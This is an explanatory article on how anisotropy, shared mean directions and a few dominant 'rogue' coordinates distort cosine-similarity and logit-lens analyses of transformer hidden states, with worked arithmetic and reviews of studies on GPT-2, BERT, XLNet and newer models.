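# Anisotropy and baseline artifacts in layerwise similarity analyses of transformers

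## What do layerwise comparisons and vocabulary readouts measure?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns each piece of a text into a vector (a list of numbers), passes that vector through a stack of layers that gradually change it, and then predicts the next piece of text. People can read the input and the prediction but not the vectors in between, so researchers who want to know what the layers do mostly use two methods. They measure how similar the vectors are to one another, or they decode a vector from the middle of the stack into words as though it came from the last layer. Tools for the second method are called lenses.

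Any two vectors have a similarity score, and a vocabulary readout turns any vector, even a random one, into a ranking of words. A high score or a sensible word can therefore come from either the model or the method, and we can't tell which without knowing what the method computes.

### From token to prediction

Transformers process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The largest version of GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers, which it looks up in an embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary item. It then adds information about the token's position in the text.

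The token vectors then pass through a series of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens (in GPT-style models, only from earlier ones), so the vector for "it" in a sentence about a tired chicken can come to carry information about the chicken. A feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately.

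Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the effect of a whole layer as

h′ = h + F(h)

where h is the vector entering the layer, F(h) is everything the layer computes, and h′ is the vector leaving it. The running total has a name, the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, spell out what it contains at any depth: the original embedding plus the sum of all the layer outputs so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, and hidden states are what all the methods below compare or decode.

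After the last layer, the model applies a final normalization to the output vector. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by amounts learned in training. The model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In many models, the unembedding matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix.

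(This is the "pre-norm" layout, in which each part of a layer normalizes its input before using it. The original transformer of 2017 normalized after each part instead. Pre-norm is now the common design, and it is the one that most of the lens literature has in mind.)

Training for next-token prediction scores the model's final probabilities. It sets no separate target for the hidden states of layer 10, which only have to be useful to later layers. What the residual stream represents also changes with depth. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as mostly representing the current token in the lower layers and usually the next token at the top.

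### Four different comparisons

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability, presents the hidden states as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Published work compares cells within a row, cells within a column, whole rows with each other, and single cells with the vocabulary. People often talk about the results as if they were one kind of evidence.

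The first two usually rely on cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular vectors, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the result, so (30, 40) and (4, 3) also have a cosine of 0.96. If a layer made every vector ten times longer without changing its direction, the cosine between its input and output would be 1, the same as if the layer had changed nothing.

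**Different tokens in one layer.** This comparison measures how similarly a model represents two tokens at a given depth. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) took words that occur in at least five different contexts and compared each word's vectors across those contexts, layer by layer. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine over all such pairs. A self-similarity of 1 means that context has no effect and the layer gives the word the same vector everywhere. The paper also measures intra-sentence similarity, which is the average cosine between each word's vector in a sentence and the mean of the sentence's word vectors.

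Comparing a token's hidden states in successive layers measures how much a layer changes the vector's direction. The usual score is Block Influence, from *ShortGPT* (2024), a method for shortening models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as one minus the cosine between a token's hidden states in one layer and the next, averaged over tokens and texts. An average cosine of 0.95 gives a Block Influence of 0.05.

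These two comparisons use the same formula but can give very different results. If a layer barely changes each token's vector, and the tokens' vectors point in all directions, the column score is close to 1 and the row score is close to 0. If a layer instead applies the same large rotation to every vector, the cosines between tokens stay exactly the same, but the cosine between a token's vectors before and after the layer can take any value. A high cosine between different tokens is therefore not evidence that layers do little, nor is a high cosine between layers evidence that tokens have become indistinguishable.

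Comparisons of whole layers or whole models use scores computed over many inputs. Two models cannot be compared vector by vector, even when their vectors have the same number of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the entire residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical behavior. The new model's hidden states would have arbitrary cosines with the original's. The rotation preserves how the inputs are arranged relative to each other, so the scores compare these arrangements. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) summarizes their similarity as a single number from 0 to 1. Mutual nearest neighbors measures how much the inputs closest to a given one in the first layer or model overlap with those closest to it in the second.

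Researchers can use either approach within one model, and the choice affects the results. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (2024) applied cosine similarity, CKA and mutual nearest neighbors to the layers of the same speech models. In every model, the layers formed two blocks of highly similar representations, one covering roughly the first two-thirds to three-quarters of the stack and the other the final four or five layers. The blocks were more distinct under CKA and mutual nearest neighbors than under cosine similarity, and mutual nearest neighbors also showed more detail within them.

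**A hidden state against the vocabulary.** The last comparison sets a single cell against all the tokens the model could output. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT* under the name of the logit lens, and it has since become course material; Jurafsky and Martin give it a section, as do van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*. In the notation of Belrose and colleagues, with W_U for the unembedding matrix, the formula is

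LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W_U

As *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes, the logit lens assumes that later layers add nothing to the residual stream, which amounts to setting every later update F(h) to zero. It also assumes that the hidden state already encodes its information in the directions the final layer uses, because the unembedding matrix learned to decode only those.

The formula includes the normalization for a similar reason. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains that training fitted the unembedding matrix to vectors that had passed through the final normalization, so an intermediate vector has to pass through it too. In an example from the Northeastern course, the top word for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" changes with depth from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet".

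### Comparing two predictions

A lens produces a probability distribution over the vocabulary, which can be compared with the model's final distribution. Comparing only the top word ignores most of the distribution. The standard measure of the difference is the KL divergence. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log₂(p(v)/q(v)), measured in bits, and it equals zero when p and q are identical.

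Suppose the model's final output p gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the readout q from a middle layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of q from p is then 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Swapping p and q gives about 0.53 bits, so the divergence depends on their order, unlike a distance.

Comparisons of vocabulary readouts across layers depend on the reference point, as nostalgebraist's post shows. Using the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the final output of a 48-layer GPT-2, nostalgebraist found an enormous jump after the first layer and then a smooth approach to the final output. This suggested that the model discards its input immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine a prediction. A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not symmetric and does not measure distance along a path through any space.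 When nostalgebraist compared the same hidden states with the input instead, the first jump remained but was far smaller, and later layers often ranked the input token in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000. In an addendum, nostalgebraist called the original picture misleading.

### Why a score needs a null baseline

A cosine of 0.9 between two occurrences of a word is little evidence that they are especially similar if randomly chosen pairs of words in the same layer score 0.88. A measure's null baseline is the score it gives when the relation in question is absent. Only the difference between a result and this baseline is evidence about that relation.

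In Ethayarajh's example, a self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that context hardly affects a word if vectors pointed evenly in all directions. But if any two words in that layer have an average cosine of 0.99, the same score means that a word's occurrences resemble each other *less* than random words do, which supports the opposite conclusion. This background level, the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens, is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh estimated it separately for every layer of every model, using 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors, and subtracted it from the raw score. *Lost in Context?* (2022), a later study of word senses, did much the same with 10,000 random words and reported both the raw score and the difference.

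The random-pair baseline suits comparisons between tokens, but it is wrong for comparing a layer's input h with its output h′, because h′ contains h. For comparisons of whole layers, a suitable baseline might be the score that remains after shuffling how inputs are paired between the two layers.

Interpreting a lens readout requires knowing what it would look like if the hidden state did not encode what the researcher thinks it does, a question the Northeastern course sets as an exercise. Wendler and colleagues (2024) had models translate between languages such as French and Chinese, and found that the middle layers often decode to English words. The models may pass through English, but the unembedding matrix was trained mostly on English text and might decode almost any vector to English more readily than to another language. Distinguishing these explanations takes a further experiment that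 controls for any bias toward English in the matrix itself.

### What people have concluded

Each of the four comparisons has a well-known claim attached to it.

Similarity between layers has been used to claim that many layers are redundant. *ShortGPT* found high cosine similarity between the inputs and outputs of layers in pre-norm models, took this as a sign that the deep layers might not be critical, and deleted layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) still uses this reasoning. It labels layers "idle" when their similarity to their neighbors exceeds 95%, which applies to layers 23 to 28 in one of its plots.

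Ethayarajh found that self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different contexts, falls toward the upper layers in all three models tested (GPT-2, BERT, and the older, non-transformer ELMo), even after subtracting the anisotropy baseline. Words like "the" and "of" had among the lowest scores, although they don't really have several meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers are more context-specific. A looser version of this claim is that a word's own meaning fades in late layers.

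Lens results have led to the claim that models form predictions early. In nostalgebraist's account, GPT-2 forms a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers refine it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes an earlier, cruder guess, in which the first layers promote generally frequent tokens because they lack information about the context, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit.

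Whole-model scores such as CKA and mutual nearest neighbors support the broadest of the four claims, that separately trained models converge on similar arrangements of the same inputs.

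## How much of a cosine similarity comes from a direction all vectors share?

Ethayarajh's conclusion that upper layers are more context-specific depends on how similar the vectors of random words are. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of two randomly chosen words is almost 1.

Vectors are isotropic when their directions are spread evenly, so that random pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0. Ethayarajh describes anisotropic vectors as occupying a narrow cone, meaning that they all start at the origin and point into the same small region of the space.

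### Ethayarajh's measurements

The sentences came from the SemEval semantic similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016. Ethayarajh ran them through ELMo, which has two layers, and through GPT-2 and BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions), which have 12 layers each.

In GPT-2, anisotropy was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also generally became more anisotropic in higher layers, but BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which builds word vectors from characters without using context. Ethayarajh therefore suggested that anisotropy is inherent to contextualization, or at least a by-product of it.

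Subtracting the baseline also changed other scores. In GPT-2, words from the same sentence had high cosines, but no higher than those of words from different sentences. In BERT, words from the same sentence became less similar in higher layers but stayed more similar than random words. In ELMo, they became more similar in higher layers.

A third score, maximum explainable variance, is the share of the variation in a word's vectors that a single direction can account for. It puts an upper bound on how well one fixed vector could replace the word's vectors in all contexts. In GPT-2 the raw share was about 30% in layers 2 to 11, which sounds substantial until one computes the same share for a random assortment of words. After subtraction, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models. Ethayarajh took this as evidence that the models don't simply pick from a short list of senses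 for each word. (Later researchers re-tested these findings after noticing that a few coordinates can dominate the cosine, which is the next section's subject.)

### The arithmetic of a shared mean

Suppose that every vector in a layer is the sum of a fixed vector m and a part that varies from token to token. The variable parts are independent, average to zero and have an expected squared length of s². For two tokens with variable parts u and v, the dot product is

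(m + u) · (m + v) = |m|² + m·v + u·m + u·v

The last three terms average to zero, leaving |m|². Each vector has an expected squared length of |m|² + s². As long as the lengths don't vary too much, this gives

average cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + s²)

With |m| = 3 and s = 1, the average cosine is 9/10, even though the tokens have nothing in common except m.

The shared part also compresses real differences between tokens into a narrow range of cosines. If u and v are perpendicular to m and point in exactly opposite directions, the cosine in this example is still 0.8, so any difference the layer encodes between two tokens can only change the cosine within the range from 0.8 to 1.

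Subtracting the random-pair baseline only partly fixes this. Split the variable part into a component that belongs to the word, with squared length a², and a component that comes from the context, with squared length c². A word's self-similarity is then (|m|² + a²) / (|m|² + a² + c²), and subtracting the baseline gives

a² / (|m|² + a² + c²)

The adjusted score no longer has the shared mean in its numerator, but still has it in its denominator. If a² and c² are both 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.5 when m is zero and 0.05 when |m| = 3, even though context changes the word's vector by the same amount in both cases. A layer can therefore look more context-specific just because m has grown. Dividing the adjusted score by one minus the baseline gives 0.5 in both cases. The effect of m matters most for GPT-2's last layer, which Ethayarajh describes as almost maximally context-specific. The baseline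 there is close to 1, so the adjusted score almost had to be close to 0.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports numbers that let us check whether a fixed vector plus independent variation is a reasonable model of real hidden states. For three models of program code, it gives both the average cosine between random pairs and the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. By the formula above, the square of that ratio should roughly equal the cosine. In Qwen2.5-Coder the ratio runs from 0.92 to 0.97 across layers, which predicts cosines from 0.85 to 0.94. The measured cosines run from 0.84 to 0.95.

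Something close to this agreement has to hold, because if one first scales all vectors to length 1, the average cosine over a large set of pairs is practically identical to the squared length of their mean. A high average cosine thus always means that the vectors share a direction. In at least one recent model, this direction is also the strongest one in the data, which isn't guaranteed. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) examined vectors entering the feedforward part of the deepest layer of Qwen3-0.6B. Nearly all of them had a positive cosine with the mean direction, which lined up with the dominant direction of the data. Their cosines with the second-strongest direction had mixed signs.

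### What an even spread would look like

When directions are spread evenly in d dimensions, the cosine between two random ones has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that one of the two unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

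In 16 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.25, so chance alone often produces sizable cosines. In 768 dimensions, the width of BERT and the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.1 between unrelated words would be unusual. In 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, sampled 2,000 vectors from GPT-2's final layer and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. After whitening, which subtracts the mean and equalizes the variance in all directions, the mean was 0.001 and the standard deviation was 0.042, close to the theoretical value of 0.036 for isotropic vectors.

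Directions can be unevenly spread even when their mean cosine is zero. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what neighboring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream, using different tokens for the two layers. The cosines had a mean of −0.004, so these updates have almost no direction in common. But their standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the value for an even spread over 4,096 dimensions, because the updates cluster in some 500 to 800 of them. The paper also uses the term "anisotropy" for this clustering.

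If all vectors lay on a single line, half of them pointing each way, every cosine would be 1 or −1, and the average would be 0. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, in *IsoScore*, argue that average random cosine is not an appropriate measure of isotropy. Their own score ignores the mean and depends only on how the variance is distributed over directions. Their objection is reasonable for describing the shape of a cloud of vectors, but estimating how much of a particular cosine is background requires the average cosine, because a shared mean raises that background.

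### Where does the shared direction come from?

The older explanation is that the training objective pushes the embeddings of rare tokens in a common direction. A model scores each vocabulary token by the dot product of the token's output embedding with the final hidden state h. Each training step moves the correct token's embedding toward h and all the others away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave them. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so training mostly pushes their embeddings away from the hidden states.

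Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this explanation must be incomplete, because the pushes cancel. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.3 and 0.2, their embeddings move by amounts proportional to +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h. These add up to zero, so the mean embedding doesn't change.

Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, breaks the balance. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. For output embeddings, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so rare tokens get larger steps. If the third token's step in the example were five times larger, the steps would sum to −0.8h instead of zero, and the mean embedding would drift.

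Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by giving all embeddings the same average in place of their own. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the ratio of the mean embedding's length to the average embedding length fell from 0.82 to 0.03. In their largest run, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, it fell less, from 0.41 to 0.14. Such a large effect from a direct intervention in the smaller model makes a strong case for the embedding matrix. It doesn't settle the question for hidden states, because the residual stream could pass on a shift in the embeddings, and dozens of layers could also add to it or cancel it.

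Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubt that rare tokens explain anisotropy in the deeper layers. Models that work on characters or bytes have few or no rare vocabulary items, yet all those they tested were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The ones that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic. They also found anisotropy outside language models. Every layer of every speech transformer they tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Results for vision transformers were more mixed (one, MiT, looked isotropic), while most vision networks built on convolutions instead of attention were isotropic.

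Godey and colleagues propose that training favors sharp attention, where the weights concentrate on a few tokens, and that a shared direction makes it easier to achieve. Each token produces a query vector, which the model compares by dot product with the key vectors of other tokens, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The researchers added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block and gradually increased that vector's length. Attention became sharper, and the outputs were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs. They then followed a BERT model through training. In almost all attention heads, the mean query and the mean key drifted into the same or opposite directions while attention sharpened.

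However, growth in the product of the mean query and the mean key can't be what sharpens attention, because the product adds the same amount to all of a token's attention scores. Adding the same amount to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output. A large mean query could still sharpen attention by magnifying the differences between keys, but that is a separate claim. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they correlate factors with anisotropy and don't prove that sharp attention requires it.

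They also report that in some models, including the speech model HuBERT, anisotropy doesn't correlate across layers with the length of the mean vector, and conclude that a shared drift isn't always the cause. The derivation above suggests a simpler explanation, that they used the length of the mean alone, while the cosine depends on that length relative to the variable part.

Anisotropy doesn't require self-attention, since ELMo is anisotropic without it. Mamba, a language model architecture that replaces attention with a running state, is a more extreme example. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared Mamba's final states for ten unrelated sentences, on topics from cats to quantum mechanics, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averages of the same model's token outputs differed clearly between sentences.

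Machina and Mercer (2024) argue in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that self-attention is not sufficient to cause anisotropy, because they found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They also followed models through training and found that these Pythia models adjust their final normalization in a way that favors isotropy, and that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predict. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to Pythia's separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

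This refutes the strong version of the claim, but perhaps only for the end of the network. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found average cosines of around 0.8 between the last-token hidden states of different prompts throughout a Pythia model, excluding the last layer. The two results are compatible if the final normalization, which includes a learned shift, removes a direction that hidden states in the earlier layers share. Comparisons of middle layers would then still need to account for that direction.

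The training objective affects the average cosine even when the architecture stays the same. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.82 in BERT's final layer but only 0.39 in a BERT with additional contrastive training, which teaches a model to push the vectors of different sentences apart. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the numbers were 0.95 and 0.48. Changing attention also has an effect. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) let a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama variant attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and random-pair similarity went up in every layer, contrary to the paper's hypothesis.

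Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to frequency in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracking token embeddings over successive training checkpoints and measuring how far each one moved from its own average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in masked words using data balanced across languages, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and slightly positive for the larger one.

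They also picture related embeddings as points near a curved surface. If frequent tokens stay within small patches of that surface, the patches are almost flat, and a few directions along the surface (tangent directions) describe nearly everything the model is trained on. Training should then strengthen those directions most. To test this, they estimated tangent directions from the models' activations during training and compared them with the actual gradients. The estimated directions contained an unusually large part of the gradient, and much more of its anisotropy than an equal number of directions pointing off the surface.

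This adds to the dispute a way for an imbalance to reinforce itself, because training acts mostly on directions that the representations already use. That could amplify a bias from the optimizer as easily as one from attention. However, this is better evidence about concentration in a few directions than about a shared mean, and the Llama updates show that a model can have the first without the second.

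Calling anisotropy "inherent" seems too strong on this evidence. The best-established cause is token frequency acting through Adam, but that evidence concerns the embedding matrix. In the hidden states of middle layers, the training objective and the attention pattern both affect anisotropy, and it's unclear how much each contributes in an ordinary language model.

### Depth and model family

GPT-2's steep rise in anisotropy toward the last layer isn't typical of newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured anisotropy in 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 random pairs per layer. In four of the families, anisotropy rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle of the network and drops sharply in the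 final two layers. The XGLM family varies most.

| Model | Vectors compared | Average cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Words in different sentences | About 0.6 in layers 2–8, near 1 in the last | Ethayarajh |
| Qwen3, OPT | Tokens in ten languages | 0.99 or more in some layers | Holmström and colleagues |
| BLOOM-560M | Tokens in ten languages | At most 0.86 | Holmström and colleagues |
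| XGLM-4.5B | Tokens in ten languages | Dips to 0.57 mid-network | Holmström and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-7B | Averages over whole programs | 0.74–0.97, depending on layer | Diera and colleagues |
| Llama, Mistral | Last tokens of different prompts | About 0.2 at most depths | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* |

A highly anisotropic model can still perform well. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 reach an anisotropy of 0.99, and they were the best of the five families at transferring what they had learned in English to other languages.

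The table's numbers aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on which vectors are paired. Llama's 0.2 comes from one token per prompt, so each pair spans two prompts. Pairs from within a single prompt behave differently. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* cites earlier work in which their similarity rises over Llama's layers, and argues that this is expected because the same tokens influence both vectors.

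Averaging over tokens also raises the average cosine similarity. The mean of n independent token vectors keeps all of the shared vector m, but the squared length of its variable part shrinks from s² to s²/n. With |m| = s = 1, the average cosine is 0.5 for single tokens and about 0.91 for averages over ten tokens. Tokens in the same text aren't independent, so the real increase is smaller, but a baseline from single tokens will still be too low for sentence vectors made by averaging tokens, even in the same layer of the same model.

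## How can a few coordinates decide the whole similarity score?

The direction that a layer's vectors share can be spread across hundreds of coordinates or lie almost entirely along one, and the average cosine can be the same in both cases. If one coordinate out of 768 contributes nearly all of the score, comparing two hidden states amounts to comparing their values in that coordinate, and a trend in cosine across layers may only reflect how that coordinate changes with depth.

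Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in four widely used models, a few coordinates have such a large mean or variance that they dominate similarity scores. They introduced the term "rogue dimensions" for these coordinates.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so a cosine splits exactly into one term per coordinate. Coordinate i contributes

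uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

to the cosine of u and v. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), each coordinate contributes 12/25, or 0.48. For (30, 4) and (40, 3), the first contributes 0.988 and the second 0.010. Averaging a coordinate's contribution over random pairs of tokens gives its part of the layer's anisotropy.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine similarity of 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia, for every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet (a transformer that learns to predict tokens in varying orders). All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates, so an even split would give each coordinate 0.13% of the total. In XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.0% of the average cosine in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate accounted for 76% and the top three together for 97%. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older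 methods that give each word one fixed vector, had average cosines of 0.13 or less, and no coordinate accounted for much more than a tenth of that.

XLNet's last layer shows how one coordinate can do this. Coordinate 667 has a mean of 180 there, while the other 767 have a mean close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. The large coordinate adds 180² = 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and all the others together add about 767 × 0.77² ≈ 455. By the formula for a shared mean from the previous section, the average cosine should be about

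32,400 / (32,400 + 455) ≈ 0.99

The measured average is lower, at 0.884, and coordinate 667 contributes 0.86 of that, or 97.3%. The estimate treats this coordinate as constant, but its value varies across tokens. If about 7% of tokens had values near zero there, its contribution would fall to roughly the measured 0.86. The simple calculation therefore explains why the score is so high but leaves out the coordinate's variation, which matters more for most uses of cosine.

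### Large means and large variances

Suppose a coordinate equals 10 for every token. It is then part of the shared mean and raises all cosines. But if the vectors have similar lengths, the most similar pairs remain the most similar, so an analysis that only ranks pairs loses little.

Suppose one coordinate has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, while the other 767 have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate adds nothing to the average cosine, because its products are positive as often as negative. But the product of two independent values with mean zero and standard deviation σ has variance σ⁴, so the large coordinate adds 10,000 to the variance of the dot product, while the other coordinates add a total of 767. The large coordinate therefore accounts for only 12% of the variance in the vectors but 93% of the variance in their dot products, and it almost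 entirely determines which pairs look similar.

A high average cosine therefore isn't enough to show that the score is useless. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that random pairs of sentences have an average cosine of 0.70 in E5-large, a model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, but no coordinate accounts for more than 0.2% of the variance. For models with variance this evenly spread, measures less sensitive to large coordinates did practically no better than cosine.

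To find out which pairs a coordinate makes similar, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates with the largest average contributions, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation is the share of variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained without it |
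|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, removing one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changes which tokens look alike. GPT-2's layer 11 is different. Its top three coordinates each supply about 27% of the average cosine. Removing the largest leaves 96.7% of the variance explained, so that coordinate mostly raises all scores together. Removing all three leaves only 35.2%, so at least one of the other two must affect the ranking of pairs. (The published figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, so they can't tell us whether a fourth or fifth matters.)

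Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that this dominance occurs in later layers. Their main comparison is between the input embeddings and the last two layers, and their full results support the conclusion better for some models than for others. In XLNet, the remaining coordinates explain at least 90% of the variance up to layer 5, then 48% in layer 6. GPT-2 also changes late, with a sharp drop at layer 9 when three coordinates are removed. But the dominance appears early in BERT, where the figure is already down to 58% in layer 2, and in RoBERTa, where removing three coordinates leaves only 26% in layer 1 and 14% in layer 2.

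They report the same problem for Euclidean distance. Their Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine figures to the last digit in every layer, which looks like a copying error, but the GPT-2 figures are not duplicates and are just as striking. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without three of the coordinates explain only 0.2% of the variance in the original distances. Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance therefore doesn't solve the problem.

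### Does the model depend on these coordinates?

A similarity score that reflects only the rogue dimensions would be a fair summary if the model used little else. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, averaged over 10,000 predictions.

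Zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate did, but far less than its share of the cosine would suggest. It had almost no effect in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, even though a single coordinate supplies 97% of the average similarity in XLNet. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

The values of the rogue dimensions also have little to do with word meaning. They often separate full stops, or the first token of the input, from everything else. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two tokens in first position is above 0.99, whatever the words are. For tokens in other positions, the averages are 0.62 and 0.56.

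### Two earlier findings, tested again

Ethayarajh had found that self-similarity in GPT-2's upper layers was barely above the random baseline. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer. Anisotropy then stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model, and the four models' curves looked much more alike. A word's self-similarity was high and clearly above the random baseline in all layers. Similarity between words in the same sentence now rose steadily with depth.

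Some of this drop was inevitable, because removing the largest contributions to an average lowers it. The informative findings are that removing only five of 768 coordinates was enough, and that the result about words changed along with the baseline. The extreme version of Ethayarajh's claim, that late layers barely preserve a word's identity, looks like an artifact. The milder version, that context has more influence in upper layers, could still be right, because a vector can identify its word and also carry a lot of context.

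Timkey and van Schijndel go further and call anisotropy itself an artifact of cosine's sensitivity to a few outlier coordinates, rather than a property of the whole space. This is partly a matter of wording. Rotating all the vectors together could spread XLNet's coordinate 667 evenly over 768 new coordinates without changing any cosine. No coordinate would then stand out, but the vectors would still share a direction. Sharing that direction does not mean the vectors are similar in everything else they encode.

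The other finding came from Bommasani and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that the last layers of these models show little or no correlation with human judgments of word similarity. Others had taken results like this as a sign that late layers become specialized for the training task. Timkey and van Schijndel retested this finding on 4,577 word pairs from four collections of human ratings. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and checked whether the cosines ranked the pairs as people did.

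With the original vectors, the correlation fell in the late layers. After standardization, which rescales every coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one, the late layers did as well as the middle layers or better. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most layers. As expected, it did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it leaves variances unchanged and one to three high-variance coordinates still determined which words looked similar.

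The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that word meaning disappears in late layers. It is weaker evidence about any single occurrence of a word, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the context that might obscure the word's own meaning. The self-similarity re-test partly addresses this limitation by comparing individual occurrences.

### Massive activations

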